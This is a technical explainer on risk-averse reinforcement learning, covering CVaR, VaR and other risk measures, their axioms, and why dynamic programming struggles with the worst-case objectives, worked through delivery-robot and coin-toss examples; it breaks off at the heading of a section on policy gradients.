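# Risk-averse reinforcement learning and imitation learning: optimising the worst outcomes and what it costs on average

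## What is a risk-averse objective, and how are the worst outcomes measured?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Standard methods evaluate the agent's behaviour by its average reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces or supplements that average with a risk measure, a number that describes how bad the worst outcomes are. Imitation learning trains the agent, without a reward, to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recorded demonstrations. Its standard methods also evaluate the agent by its average result, so a risk measure can replace the average there too.

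Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that average behaviour is a poor standard for a self-driving car, because few passengers would be satisfied with one that avoids crashing only on average. Planning only for the worst possible outcome also fails, because a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay parked. Most risk measures in use fall between the average and the worst case.

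### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* (Luo, 2024) lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

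A policy gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. The agent begins in some state, draws an action from its policy, receives a reward, lands in a new state and repeats. One such run is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when the run never ends. Tasks that do end can use γ = 1.

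The same policy can produce very different returns from the same starting state, because transitions and rewards involve chance and the policy may also randomise. More data does not remove this randomness. Luo distinguishes it from model uncertainty, the agent's ignorance of how its environment works, which exploration can reduce. The risk-neutral objective is to find the policy with the highest average return, E[G]. It did well in Atari video games and Go, but Luo points out that those games are deterministic, so returns varied little around the average. A risk-averse objective keeps the same process, policy and return, but maximises a different summary of G.

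A simple example is a delivery robot choosing between two routes. The short route returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50, for a crash, with probability 0.05. The long route always returns 6. The short route's average return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so a risk-neutral robot takes it and crashes on one trip in twenty.

An engineer who dislikes this could keep the average as the objective and raise the penalty for a crash. Any penalty above 70 makes the long route better on average. Majumdar and Pavone warn that such adjustments quickly turn into "cost function hacking". In this example, the original penalty of 50 may have been an honest estimate of the damage. An inflated penalty mixes that estimate with the owner's aversion to risk, and nobody can recover either from the combined number.

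### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The worst outcomes are the fraction α (alpha) of outcomes with the lowest returns, where α is a chosen value such as 0.1. The value at risk, or VaR, is the α-quantile of the return, which is the smallest level x such that the return is x or less with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α shrinks to 0 it approaches the worst case.

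In terms of returns, *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the best result among the worst 10 percent of cases, and CVaR as the average result in those cases. Only CVaR depends on how bad the tail is. The short route has a VaR of 10 at α = 0.1 because crashes make up 5 percent of trips, and the VaR would still be 10 if the penalty for a crash were five million instead of 50. A robot that maximises VaR therefore takes the short route at every α above 0.05.

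Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example. One option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2; the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so by this measure the second is better. VaR is still useful for some problems. Requiring the VaR of the return to stay above a threshold caps the probability that the return falls below it. This is known in engineering as a chance constraint, and Majumdar and Pavone accept it for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle. VaR is unsuitable when some bad outcomes are much worse than others.

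CVaR never exceeds VaR at the same α, so a policy with a high CVaR also has a high VaR. CVaR is a static risk measure when it is applied once to the return of a whole trajectory. This is a problem when an agent makes repeated decisions, because the ranking of two plans can change partway through the trajectory.

### Three ways to write CVaR

**The tail average.** Write q(p) for the p-quantile of the return X. Then

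CVaR(X) = (1/α) × the integral of q(p) from p = 0 to p = α.

For the short route, q(p) is −50 up to p = 0.05 and 10 after that. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes is half crashes and half ordinary trips, each with weight 0.05, so CVaR is (0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20, compared with 6 for the long route.

That tail has to include some ordinary trips and leave out the rest, and a common shortcut gets this wrong. The shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below VaR. Here VaR is 10, every trip returns 10 or less, and the "tail average" comes out at 7, the plain mean. Acerbi and Tasche repair the formula by subtracting the surplus probability:

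CVaR(X) = (1/α) × ( E[X; X ≤ VaR] − VaR × (P(X ≤ VaR) − α) ),

where E[X; X ≤ VaR] counts outcomes above VaR as zero. The example gives (7 − 10 × 0.9) / 0.1 = −20 again. With a continuous distribution the correction vanishes and the shortcut is harmless. With a finite list of outcomes, which is what a simulator or a log of past runs supplies, the safe recipe is to sort the n sampled returns and average the lowest αn of them.

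The choice of α hardly matters in this example. From α = 0.05 upwards the short route's CVaR is

(0.05 × (−50) + (α − 0.05) × 10) / α = 10 − 3/α,

and below 0.05 it is simply −50. The expression reaches 6 at α = 0.75. CVaR thus ranks the long route higher for every α below 0.75, and only someone who averages over more than three quarters of all outcomes ends up agreeing with the mean.

**The best threshold.** Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to compute CVaR without first locating the quantile. Translated from losses to returns, their formula is

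CVaR(X) = max over y of { y − (1/α) × E[(y − X)₊] },

where (y − X)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of y, or zero if it does not. One can read y as a target. A higher target earns more credit, and each unit of expected shortfall below it costs 1/α.

For the short route at α = 0.1, only a crash falls short of y when y is between −50 and 10. The expression is then y − 10 × 0.05 × (y + 50) = 0.5y − 25, which rises from −50 at y = −50 to −20 at y = 10. Above 10, ordinary trips fall short as well, and the expression becomes 70 − 9y, which is already down to −29 at y = 11. The maximum, −20, is the CVaR, and it occurs at y = 10, which is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the VaR always attains the maximum, so the calculation gives both. Their proof assumes a distribution without jumps. The sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, derives CVaR's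 properties for discrete distributions such as this one.

The formula is useful for optimisation because maximising CVaR over a set of decisions gives the same answer as maximising the expression in braces over the decision and y together, and for a fixed y that expression is an ordinary average. With n samples, one can estimate it by subtracting 1/(αn) times the total shortfall below y from y. For portfolios of shares and bonds, where the return is linear in the amounts held, Rockafellar and Uryasev turn the sampled problem into a linear program, which standard software solves to the global optimum. The guarantee of a global optimum depends on convexity, so it does not extend to a neural-network policy, whose return is not a concave function of its parameters, although the formula remains valid there.

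**The worst reweighting.** Multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor w of at least 0 and at most 1/α, chosen so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. CVaR is the lowest average obtainable in this way:

CVaR(X) = min over w of E[w × X], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

At α = 0.1, the cap lets a probability be multiplied by at most 10. Raising the crash probability by that factor, from 0.05 to 0.5, gives the lowest average. The probability of an ordinary trip then falls from 0.95 to 0.5, a factor of about 0.53, and the average is 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 = −20. Reweighting doesn't change the long route's average, because that route always returns 6. In this form, CVaR is the plain average after an adversary has changed the probabilities, within the cap, to make that average as low as possible.

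### What a sensible measure should satisfy

CVaR is one summary among many, and finance has a standard list of requirements for choosing between them. Acerbi and Tasche trace it to two papers by Philippe Artzner and colleagues, from 1997 and 1999. Measures that meet its four axioms are coherent. Majumdar and Pavone carry the axioms over to robotics by imagining an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit large enough to cover the damage they may do. In the convention of returns, where a higher score is better and the score is the deposit with its sign reversed, the four are these:

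- *Monotonicity.* If one policy returns at least as much as another in every circumstance, its score is at least as high. Nobody should demand a larger deposit for the robot that never does worse.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding a certain amount c to every return adds c to the score. A guaranteed payment carries no risk and is worth its face value.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Counting in cents instead of dollars should not change anyone's decision.
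- *Superadditivity* (subadditivity when one counts costs). Two activities together score at least the sum of their separate scores. One may do well while the other does badly, so pooling them should not create risk.

VaR meets the first three axioms but fails superadditivity. Suppose two robots take the short route independently and α = 0.08. Each has a VaR of 10, because its crash probability of 0.05 is below 0.08. But the chance that at least one crashes is 0.0975, which is above 0.08, so the VaR of their combined return is −40, far below the sum of their separate VaRs, 20. CVaR is −27.5 for each robot and about −41.9 for the pair, which is above the sum of −55, as the axiom requires. Acerbi and Tasche describe how a bank's branches may each hold enough capital for their own VaR but together hold far too little. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision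 replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

Majumdar and Pavone add two requirements to the four. The first, law invariance, is that returns with the same distribution must get the same score. The second is that when two returns always rise and fall together, the score of their sum must equal the sum of their scores, because a fall in one is never offset by a rise in the other. CVaR, the mean and the worst case satisfy all six.

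Some of these axioms may be harder to justify outside finance. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that superadditivity suits low-level control. A humanoid robot may be penalised both for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it cannot do the two separately, so comparing their joint risk with their separate risks has no clear meaning. Their deposit argument also assumes that costs are in money, which is not true of many reward functions in reinforcement learning. Monotonicity requires neither separable actions nor monetary costs, and it is the axiom whose violation is most harmful.

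### Variance and its faults

The older way to express risk aversion is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. This is easy to compute and explain, and Luo notes that it remains common in reinforcement learning. Its main fault is that variance measures deviations from the mean in both directions, so the objective penalises unexpectedly good results as much as unexpectedly bad ones.

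Suppose the robot has a third option, a lucky route that returns 4 with probability 0.95 and 64 with probability 0.05. Its returns mirror those of the short route around the same mean of 7, so both routes have a variance of 171. Any objective based only on mean and variance therefore scores them equally, although the worst return is −50 on the short route and 4 on the lucky one.

Minimising the mean plus the variance of the cost can lead a robot to choose the worse controller. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four circumstances. The first never costs more and sometimes costs less, yet its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, so the robot picks the second. This objective violates monotonicity because the first controller's occasional cost of 1 raises the variance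 by more than it lowers the mean.

Mean-variance also fails positive homogeneity, because doubling every return quadruples the variance. For the same reason, it fails superadditivity when two robots' returns rise and fall together. It does satisfy translation invariance, because adding a constant to every return shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. The table in Majumdar and Pavone incorrectly lists mean-variance as failing this axiom, though variance without the mean does fail it.

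Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that when returns follow a normal distribution and the investor's minimum average return is a binding constraint, the portfolio with the least variance also has the best VaR and the best CVaR, for any α up to 0.5. This is because a normal distribution is fully described by its mean and variance, so once the mean is fixed, every sensible measure of risk depends only on the variance. But a normal distribution leaves out rare failures, so the result is of little use for the robot on the short route.

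Luo reports that variance also causes a problem in training, because its squared term makes policy updates unstable and sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Luo proposes using Gini deviation instead, which is based on the absolute difference between two sampled returns. This makes the updates more stable, but like variance, it measures spread in both directions.

### Entropic and spectral measures

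Three further families appear often enough to need definitions. The entropic risk measure is

−(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)],

with θ > 0 as the degree of risk aversion. It has no cut-off. Every outcome counts, with a weight that grows exponentially as the return falls. For θ near 0 it behaves like the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, and for large θ it approaches the worst case. The short route scores 5.97 at θ = 0.01, already a shade below the long route's 6, and −20.5 at θ = 0.1. Majumdar and Pavone note its popularity in control theory. It is monotone and translation invariant but satisfies neither of the other two axioms. The practical consequence of failing homogeneity is that θ means nothing without the units of reward: rescale the rewards, and the same θ expresses a different attitude to risk.

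Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, removes that dependence by optimising over θ:

EVaR(X) = sup over θ > 0 of { −(1/θ) × log( E[exp(−θX)] / α ) }.

EVaR is coherent and has a reweighting form like CVaR's. It caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reweighted and original probabilities at log(1/α), whereas CVaR caps the factor on each outcome at 1/α. EVaR's limit allows every reweighting that CVaR allows and some others, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α. For the short route at α = 0.1, EVaR allows a crash probability of about 0.89, compared with CVaR's maximum of 0.5, and the score drops to about −43.

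Spectral measures generalise the tail average. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, takes a weighted average of all the quantiles,

the integral of φ(p) × q(p) from p = 0 to p = 1,

and proves that the result is coherent exactly when the weights φ are non-negative, sum to 1 and never increase as p goes from the worst outcomes to the best. In Acerbi's words, a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". CVaR has a flat weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α and nothing elsewhere. VaR puts all its weight on the single point p = α and none on anything worse, which is why it fails.

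A drawback of CVaR's flat profile is that it ignores differences outside the tail. On the lucky route, variance penalises the 64, while CVaR at 0.1 neither penalises nor rewards it, so the route would score 4 with or without the prize. Acerbi points out that someone who cares about differences outside the tail needs a φ that stays above zero everywhere. The simplest choice is the mean-CVaR objective, a weighted combination of the average and the CVaR. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the short route scores −6.5, and it beats the long route only when the mean carries more than 96 percent of the weight. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different values of α. Majumdar and Pavone, who call these measures distortion risk metrics, identify the class with the measures that satisfy all six of their axioms. No theorem determines which member of the class to use, so someone has to choose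 φ according to their preferences.

| Measure | Short route | Long route | Lucky route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Variance | 171 | 0 | 171 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −20 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean-CVaR, equal weights | −6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | −20.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| EVaR, α = 0.1 | −43 | 6 | 4 |

### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers on this topic differ in two notational conventions, and mixing them up reverses conclusions. Some papers describe outcomes as returns, so the bad tail is on the left and one maximises CVaR. Others describe them as costs or losses, so the bad tail is on the right and one minimises it. Papers also differ in whether the level is the fraction of outcomes inside the tail or outside it, so "CVaR at 0.9" can mean the average of the worst 90% of outcomes or of the worst 10%.

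| Source | Random quantity | Level | To convert to returns and a tail fraction α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | Loss | Confidence β, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 | Set α = 1 − β and reverse the sign |
| Acerbi and Tasche | Profit, with the risk stated as a loss | Tail fraction | Reverse the sign of the result |
| Majumdar and Pavone | Cost | Tail fraction | Reverse the sign |

Expected shortfall, average value at risk and tail value at risk usually mean CVaR, but not in every paper. Acerbi uses "conditional value at risk" only for the shortcut that averages everything at or below VaR, and writes that this average is not coherent in general. That is true of the shortcut, but not of the tail average that most later authors call CVaR.

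## Why can the worst outcomes not be optimised one step at a time?

Most reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working backwards through it one step at a time. For the average return, the central tool is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)].

Here V(s) is the highest average return the agent can get from state s, r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Once the agent knows V for every possible next state, it can find the best action by looking one step ahead, without comparing whole trajectories.

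The equation depends on the tower property of averages, which means that the overall average equals the average of the branch averages. Raising the average in one branch therefore always raises the overall average, so the best action in a state is the same however the agent got there. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) points out that most static risk measures lack this property. An agent that maximises CVaR afresh at every step may therefore fail to maximise the CVaR of its whole return.

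### Changing the plan halfway

Suppose a fair coin pays 0 or 10. The agent sees the result and then chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 10. It has four possible plans, because it can decide separately what to do after a 0 and after a 10.

| After a 0 | After a 10 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 9 | 4 | 7.33 |
| Sure 4 | Gamble | 9.5 | 4 | 6 |
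| Gamble | Sure 4 | 9.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 10 | 5 | 6.67 |

At α = 0.5, the two plans that gamble after a 0 have a CVaR of 5, and the other two have a CVaR of 4. If the coin comes up 0 and the agent recalculates CVaR for the remaining rewards with the same α, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the sure 4 has a CVaR of 4, so the agent takes the 4. An agent that always recalculates like this gets a CVaR of 4 over the whole trajectory instead of 5. Researchers call this reversal "time inconsistency".

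This happens because the two calculations average over different outcomes. Under the plan that gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 4 after a 10, the worst half of outcomes are exactly those that begin with a 0. All of them count equally, so after a 0 the agent should compare the gamble's plain average of 5 with the sure 4. If it applies α = 0.5 again, it averages only the worst half of those outcomes, a quarter of the original total.

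An agent that sticks to the original plan can look reckless, because it responds to bad luck with a gamble that could leave it with a total of zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose risk matters. The owner of a large fleet who cares about the average of the worst half of trips should want the gamble, but a passenger already on one of the bad trips may not.

CVaR can also require the agent to remember the past. At α = 0.75, the best plan gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 4 after a 10, for a CVaR of 8. If both coin results lead to the same state, a policy that depends only on the state must act the same way after either result, and its CVaR is at most 7.33. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because the CVaR of a mixture of two distributions never exceeds the higher of their CVaRs. A risk-neutral objective always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state,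 but CVaR may not, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Adding a target to the state

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) reduces the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state. The reduction can start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the maximum over y of y − (1/α) × E[(y − G)₊]. For a fixed target y, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall E[(y − G)₊], which is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming applies. The state has to be larger because the shortfall depends on the total reward, which the state does not normally include.

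The repair is to add the reward so far to the state or, equivalently, the amount b that the agent still needs to reach its target. This number starts at y, and after each reward it becomes (b − r)/γ, where dividing by γ restates the target in terms of the next step's rewards. Let U(s, b) be the lowest expected shortfall from state s with b still needed. Then

U(s, b) = min over a of γE[U(s′, (b − r)/γ)],

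and at the end of the trajectory U is b if b is positive and zero otherwise. The highest CVaR obtainable from the starting state s₀ is the maximum over y of y − U(s₀, y)/α.

With γ = 1, four targets in the coin example give these results:

| Target y | Best after a 0 | Best after a 10 | Expected shortfall | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sure 4 | Either | 0 | 4 | 4 |
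| 10 | Gamble | Either | 2.5 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 14 | Gamble | Sure 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | Gamble | Gamble | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |

The highest scores, 5 and 8, match the best plans in the first table. The agent also no longer departs from its plan partway through. If its target is 10 and the coin yields 0, the remaining target is still 10. The expected shortfall is then 6 with the sure 4 and 5 with the gamble, so the agent gambles, as planned.

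Bäuerle and Ott treat discounted problems with finite and infinite horizons, and give conditions under which an optimal policy exists. The method also extends beyond CVaR. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) surveys problems that use an optimized certainty equivalent, which is the maximum over y of y + E[u(X − y)] for some function u. CVaR and the entropic risk measure both have this form, and for any such measure the agent can fix y and track what remains. For VaR, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses the same extra number but minimises the probability of ending at or below the target, instead of the expected shortfall.

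The main drawback is the size of the new state space. Even if the original problem has only a few states, b can take any value in a continuous range, and that range widens as rewards accumulate. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same construction with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, so the accumulated cost after t steps can be anywhere from 0 to t. Over 100 steps, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 would multiply the number of states by about 10,000. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) also notes that algorithms with an augmented state typically need more computation.

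The search over y can also miss the best plan. For a fixed policy, the score is concave in y, so it has a single peak. But the best policy changes with y, and the maximum of several concave functions may have several peaks. In the coin example at α = 0.4, the score reaches 4 at y = 4, falls to 3 at y = 8 and rises again to 3.75 at y = 10. A search that starts at y = 9 and only moves uphill would settle on the wrong plan, so the search has to cover the whole range to be sure of finding the best one.

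### Adding a risk level to the state

A second approach tries to avoid the unbounded target by tracking a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. It starts from the worst-reweighting form of CVaR, with the adversary choosing a factor ξ(s′) for the probability of each next state s′, within the same limits as before. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler showed that

CVaR at α of G = min over ξ of E[ξ(s′) × CVaR at αξ(s′) of G given s′].

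The level changes from α to αξ(s′) because the adversary has already used part of its allowance. In the coin example at α = 0.5, suppose the plan gambles only after a 0. The adversary doubles the probability of a 0 and reduces the probability of a 10 to zero. The level after a 0 is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and CVaR at level 1 is the mean, 5. The original plan required the same switch to plain averages.

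Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone turned this formula into an optimisation method in 2015. As Hau and colleagues describe it, the method works backwards and chooses the best action for each combination of state and risk level. A grid of risk levels between 0 and 1 works whatever the scale of the rewards, and a single table seemed to provide the optimal policy for every α. Several later papers adopted the method, and one applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. In the coin example it gives the right answer, 5.

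Hau and colleagues proved that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

The best attainable CVaR, computed directly, is 0. With the sure 0, the agent gets 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so its CVaR is 0. With the gamble, it gets −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half then consists of all the −50s and some of the 10s, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

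For the risk-level method, let z be the probability of state A after the adversary's changes. In this example, z is also the new risk level in state A. The total score depends on z as follows:

| z | Sure 0 | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The adversary picks the lowest score available. If the agent has to commit to one action first, the lowest score is 0 for the sure 0 and −14 for the gamble, so the agent does best with the sure 0. The risk-level method instead takes the better action at each z and then finds the lowest score, which is 4. This amounts to letting the agent see the adversary's choice before acting. No actual policy can do that, because the agent arrives in state A and has to act without seeing that choice. Chow and his co-authors assumed that the order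 of the two choices makes no difference, in which case the method would be correct.

The error can also lead to a bad policy. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, state B gives a reward of 200, and state A has three actions. The first gives a sure 0, the second is a moderate gamble that returns −100 or 400 with equal probability, and the third is a bold gamble with a higher average. At α = 0.5 the moderate gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50. The risk-level method computes a value of 100 and selects one of the other two actions, whose true CVaR is 0. It does not select the moderate gamble at any risk level, and changing the payoffs of the bold gamble can make the loss arbitrarily large.

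Hau and colleagues confirm that Pflug and Pichler's formula gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy. They add that methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected.

### Why the risk level becomes inconsistent

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure by examining the policy the method produces in the second example. In state A, this policy takes the bold gamble at risk levels above 0.5 and the sure 0 at 0.5 or below.

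Starting from α = 0.5, the adversary's best choice under this method is to leave the probabilities unchanged. The level in state A stays at 0.5, the agent takes the sure 0, and the computed value is the average of 0 and 200, which is 100. But an agent that behaves this way gets 0 in half of all cases, so the worst half of its outcomes consists entirely of visits to state A. To reproduce that worst half, the adversary would have to double the probability of state A, which would raise the level there to 1, where the policy takes the bold gamble. No single level can therefore match both the agent's behaviour, which requires a level of at most 0.5, and the worst half of its outcomes, which requires a level of 1.

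Godbout and Durand prove that the method never underestimates the CVaR of a policy that depends on the risk level. The computed value is exact when the levels can be assigned consistently along every history, and too high otherwise. No conflict can arise if the policy ignores the risk level, so the formula works for evaluating ordinary policies. It fails when the method searches for the best policy, because choosing the policy with the highest computed value tends to select one whose value is overestimated.

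They also show that no single table of actions for each state and risk level can be optimal for every starting α. In the same problem, the sure 0 is best for α below 0.375, the moderate gamble from 0.375 to 0.6875, and the bold gamble from 0.6875 upwards. Whether the agent starts with α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the consistent level in state A is 0.5 if it follows the best plan for that value, so the table would need three different actions in the same cell.

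Godbout and Durand therefore recommend a separate policy for each α. They describe Bäuerle and Ott's method as also limited to one α, but its function U(s, b) does not involve α, so one table of U over the full range of targets works for every α. Only the search over y has to be repeated. The two coin columns above came from the same calculation.

The risk-level approach may still be useful for a single α. For the same problem, Godbout and Durand give a policy that takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 and above. This policy is optimal at α = 0.5, and the method correctly computes its value as 50. They leave open whether every policy has a version that the method can evaluate without error.

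### Applying the measure again at every step

A third option is to change the objective so that a one-step equation holds by definition. A nested risk measure replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a measure of risk:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR at α of [r + γV(s′)].

Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010). He defined a class of Markov risk measures and derived dynamic programming equations and a value iteration method for finite-horizon and discounted infinite-horizon problems. The agent needs no extra state and never reverses its plan. In the coin example at α = 0.5, it plans from the start to take the sure 4 after a 0, and does so.

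Nested CVaR can be far more pessimistic than static CVaR. Suppose an agent tosses two fair coins, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.5. The nested calculation starts with the second coin, whose CVaR is 0. It adds this to the first coin's reward and takes the CVaR again, which also gives 0. With 100 coins, the static CVaR is about 46, while the nested CVaR is still 0, the lowest possible total.

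Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole trajectory by at most 1/α. Under nested CVaR, which is applied one step at a time, it can multiply by up to 1/α at each step, so the factor can reach (1/α)^T over T steps. At α = 0.1, three steps allow a factor of 1,000.

However, an agent's average return over its worst trajectories can be lower than its nested CVaR, so nested CVaR is not always stricter than static CVaR. Suppose α is 0.5 and two branches are equally likely. One always returns 0, and the other returns −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.75. Both branches have a CVaR of 0, so the nested CVaR is 0. Across both branches, the worst half of outcomes consists of −10 with probability 0.125 and 0 with probability 0.375, so the static CVaR is −2.5.

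The nested value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the agent learned both coin results at once, the nested CVaR would be 0.5 instead of 0. A control system that makes ten decisions a second would therefore get a different score from one that makes a single decision a second, even if both produced the same distribution of returns.

Static CVaR suits an owner or a regulator who needs to check the figure against records of past runs, but the agent must track extra information and stick to a plan that may look wrong halfway through. Nested CVaR is easier to compute and suits an agent that must justify each decision by applying the same standard to the rest of the run. However, it is not the average of any fixed fraction of trajectories, so nested CVaR with α = 0.1 is a poor guide to the worst tenth of trips.

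### Measures that do decompose

The entropic risk measure avoids this trade-off, because its static and nested versions agree. It is based on the average of exp(−θG), and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(−θ(r + G′)) = exp(−θr) × exp(−θG′),

where G′ is the return after the next reward. The averages can therefore be taken one step at a time. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is

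V(s) = max over a of −(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θ(r + V(s′)))].

With θ = 1, each of the two coins that pay 0 or 1 is worth about 0.38, and the pair is worth about 0.76 whether we evaluate the coins together or one after the other.

With discounting, θ must be multiplied by γ at each step, because the measure of γG′ at θ equals γ times the measure of G′ at θγ. The agent therefore becomes less risk-averse over time, and its policy depends on the time step but not on the history.

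This simplicity limits which preferences the measure can represent. Reward already collected adds the same constant to every option, so it never affects the next choice. In the first coin example, an entropic agent gambles after both results if θ is below about 0.082, and takes the sure 4 after both if θ is higher. No value of θ makes it strictly prefer the best plan for CVaR at α = 0.75, which is to gamble after a 0 and take the sure 4 after a 10.

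EVaR builds on the same equation. Its definition can be rewritten as

EVaR = sup over θ > 0 of { entropic risk at θ + (log α)/θ }.

The agent can maximise over θ and over policies in either order, so it can fix θ first. The second term is then the same for every policy, which leaves only an entropic problem to solve. The agent can solve this problem for a range of θ values and keep the policy with the highest total. This requires repeated computation but no extra state.

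By contrast, tracking a risk level works even less well for EVaR than for CVaR. Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a recursion of this kind in 2022, but Hau and colleagues found that it can overestimate EVaR even for a fixed policy. In their example, the agent has no choices to make and receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. With α at 0.75, the recursion gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, but the true EVaR is about 0.14.

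VaR does have a correct recursion based on risk levels. Hau and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Xiaocheng Li and co-authors, correcting its treatment of cases where several values qualify as the α-quantile. To guarantee a return z except with probability α, the agent divides this allowed probability of failure among the possible next states, then guarantees the highest return it can in each state within that state's share. The agent chooses both the division and its actions to maximise the return, so the order of these choices doesn't matter. The order matters for CVaR because the adversary chooses the division.

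In the coin example at α = 0.3, the agent can allow a failure probability of 0.5 after a 0 and 0.1 after a 10, which average to 0.3. It gambles after a 0 and gets 10 half the time. It already has enough after a 10, so its VaR is 10.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, found a simpler equation that does not require the agent to solve for the best division. Let q(s, α, a) be the best VaR obtainable by taking action a in state s at level α. Then

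q(s, α, a) = VaR at α of [r + γ × max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′)],

where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the coin example, the best VaR for the whole return after a 0 is 4 if u is below 0.5 and 10 if it is above. After a 10, the corresponding values are 14 and 20. The four values are equally likely, and their 0.3-quantile is 10, as before.

While acting, the agent tracks how much of the promised return it still needs and uses the lowest risk level that provides it. After receiving 0, it still needs 10. The lowest level that provides 10 is 0.5, and at that level the agent gambles.

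Because the new equation needs only sampled next states and random numbers, an agent can learn q from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. It uses Q-learning, which adjusts its estimates after each observed step, here by quantile regression. Risk levels are continuous, so the algorithm uses a grid and computes lower and upper bounds on the true values. Hau and colleagues describe it as the first such method that provably optimises VaR. On problems small enough to store in a table, it converged to the dynamic programming solution and outperformed earlier algorithms. Policy-gradient methods can also use the equation.

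The equation does not hold for CVaR. In the coin example, the worst half of the values 4, 10, 14 and 20 averages 7, but the best CVaR that any plan achieves at α = 0.5 is 5. The 4 comes from taking the sure amount after a 0 and the 10 from gambling after a 0, and no single plan does both. VaR depends on only one point of the distribution, so one plan can achieve it, whereas CVaR averages over values that come from different plans.

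## How is CVaR added to a policy-gradient learner, and why does it learn slowly?

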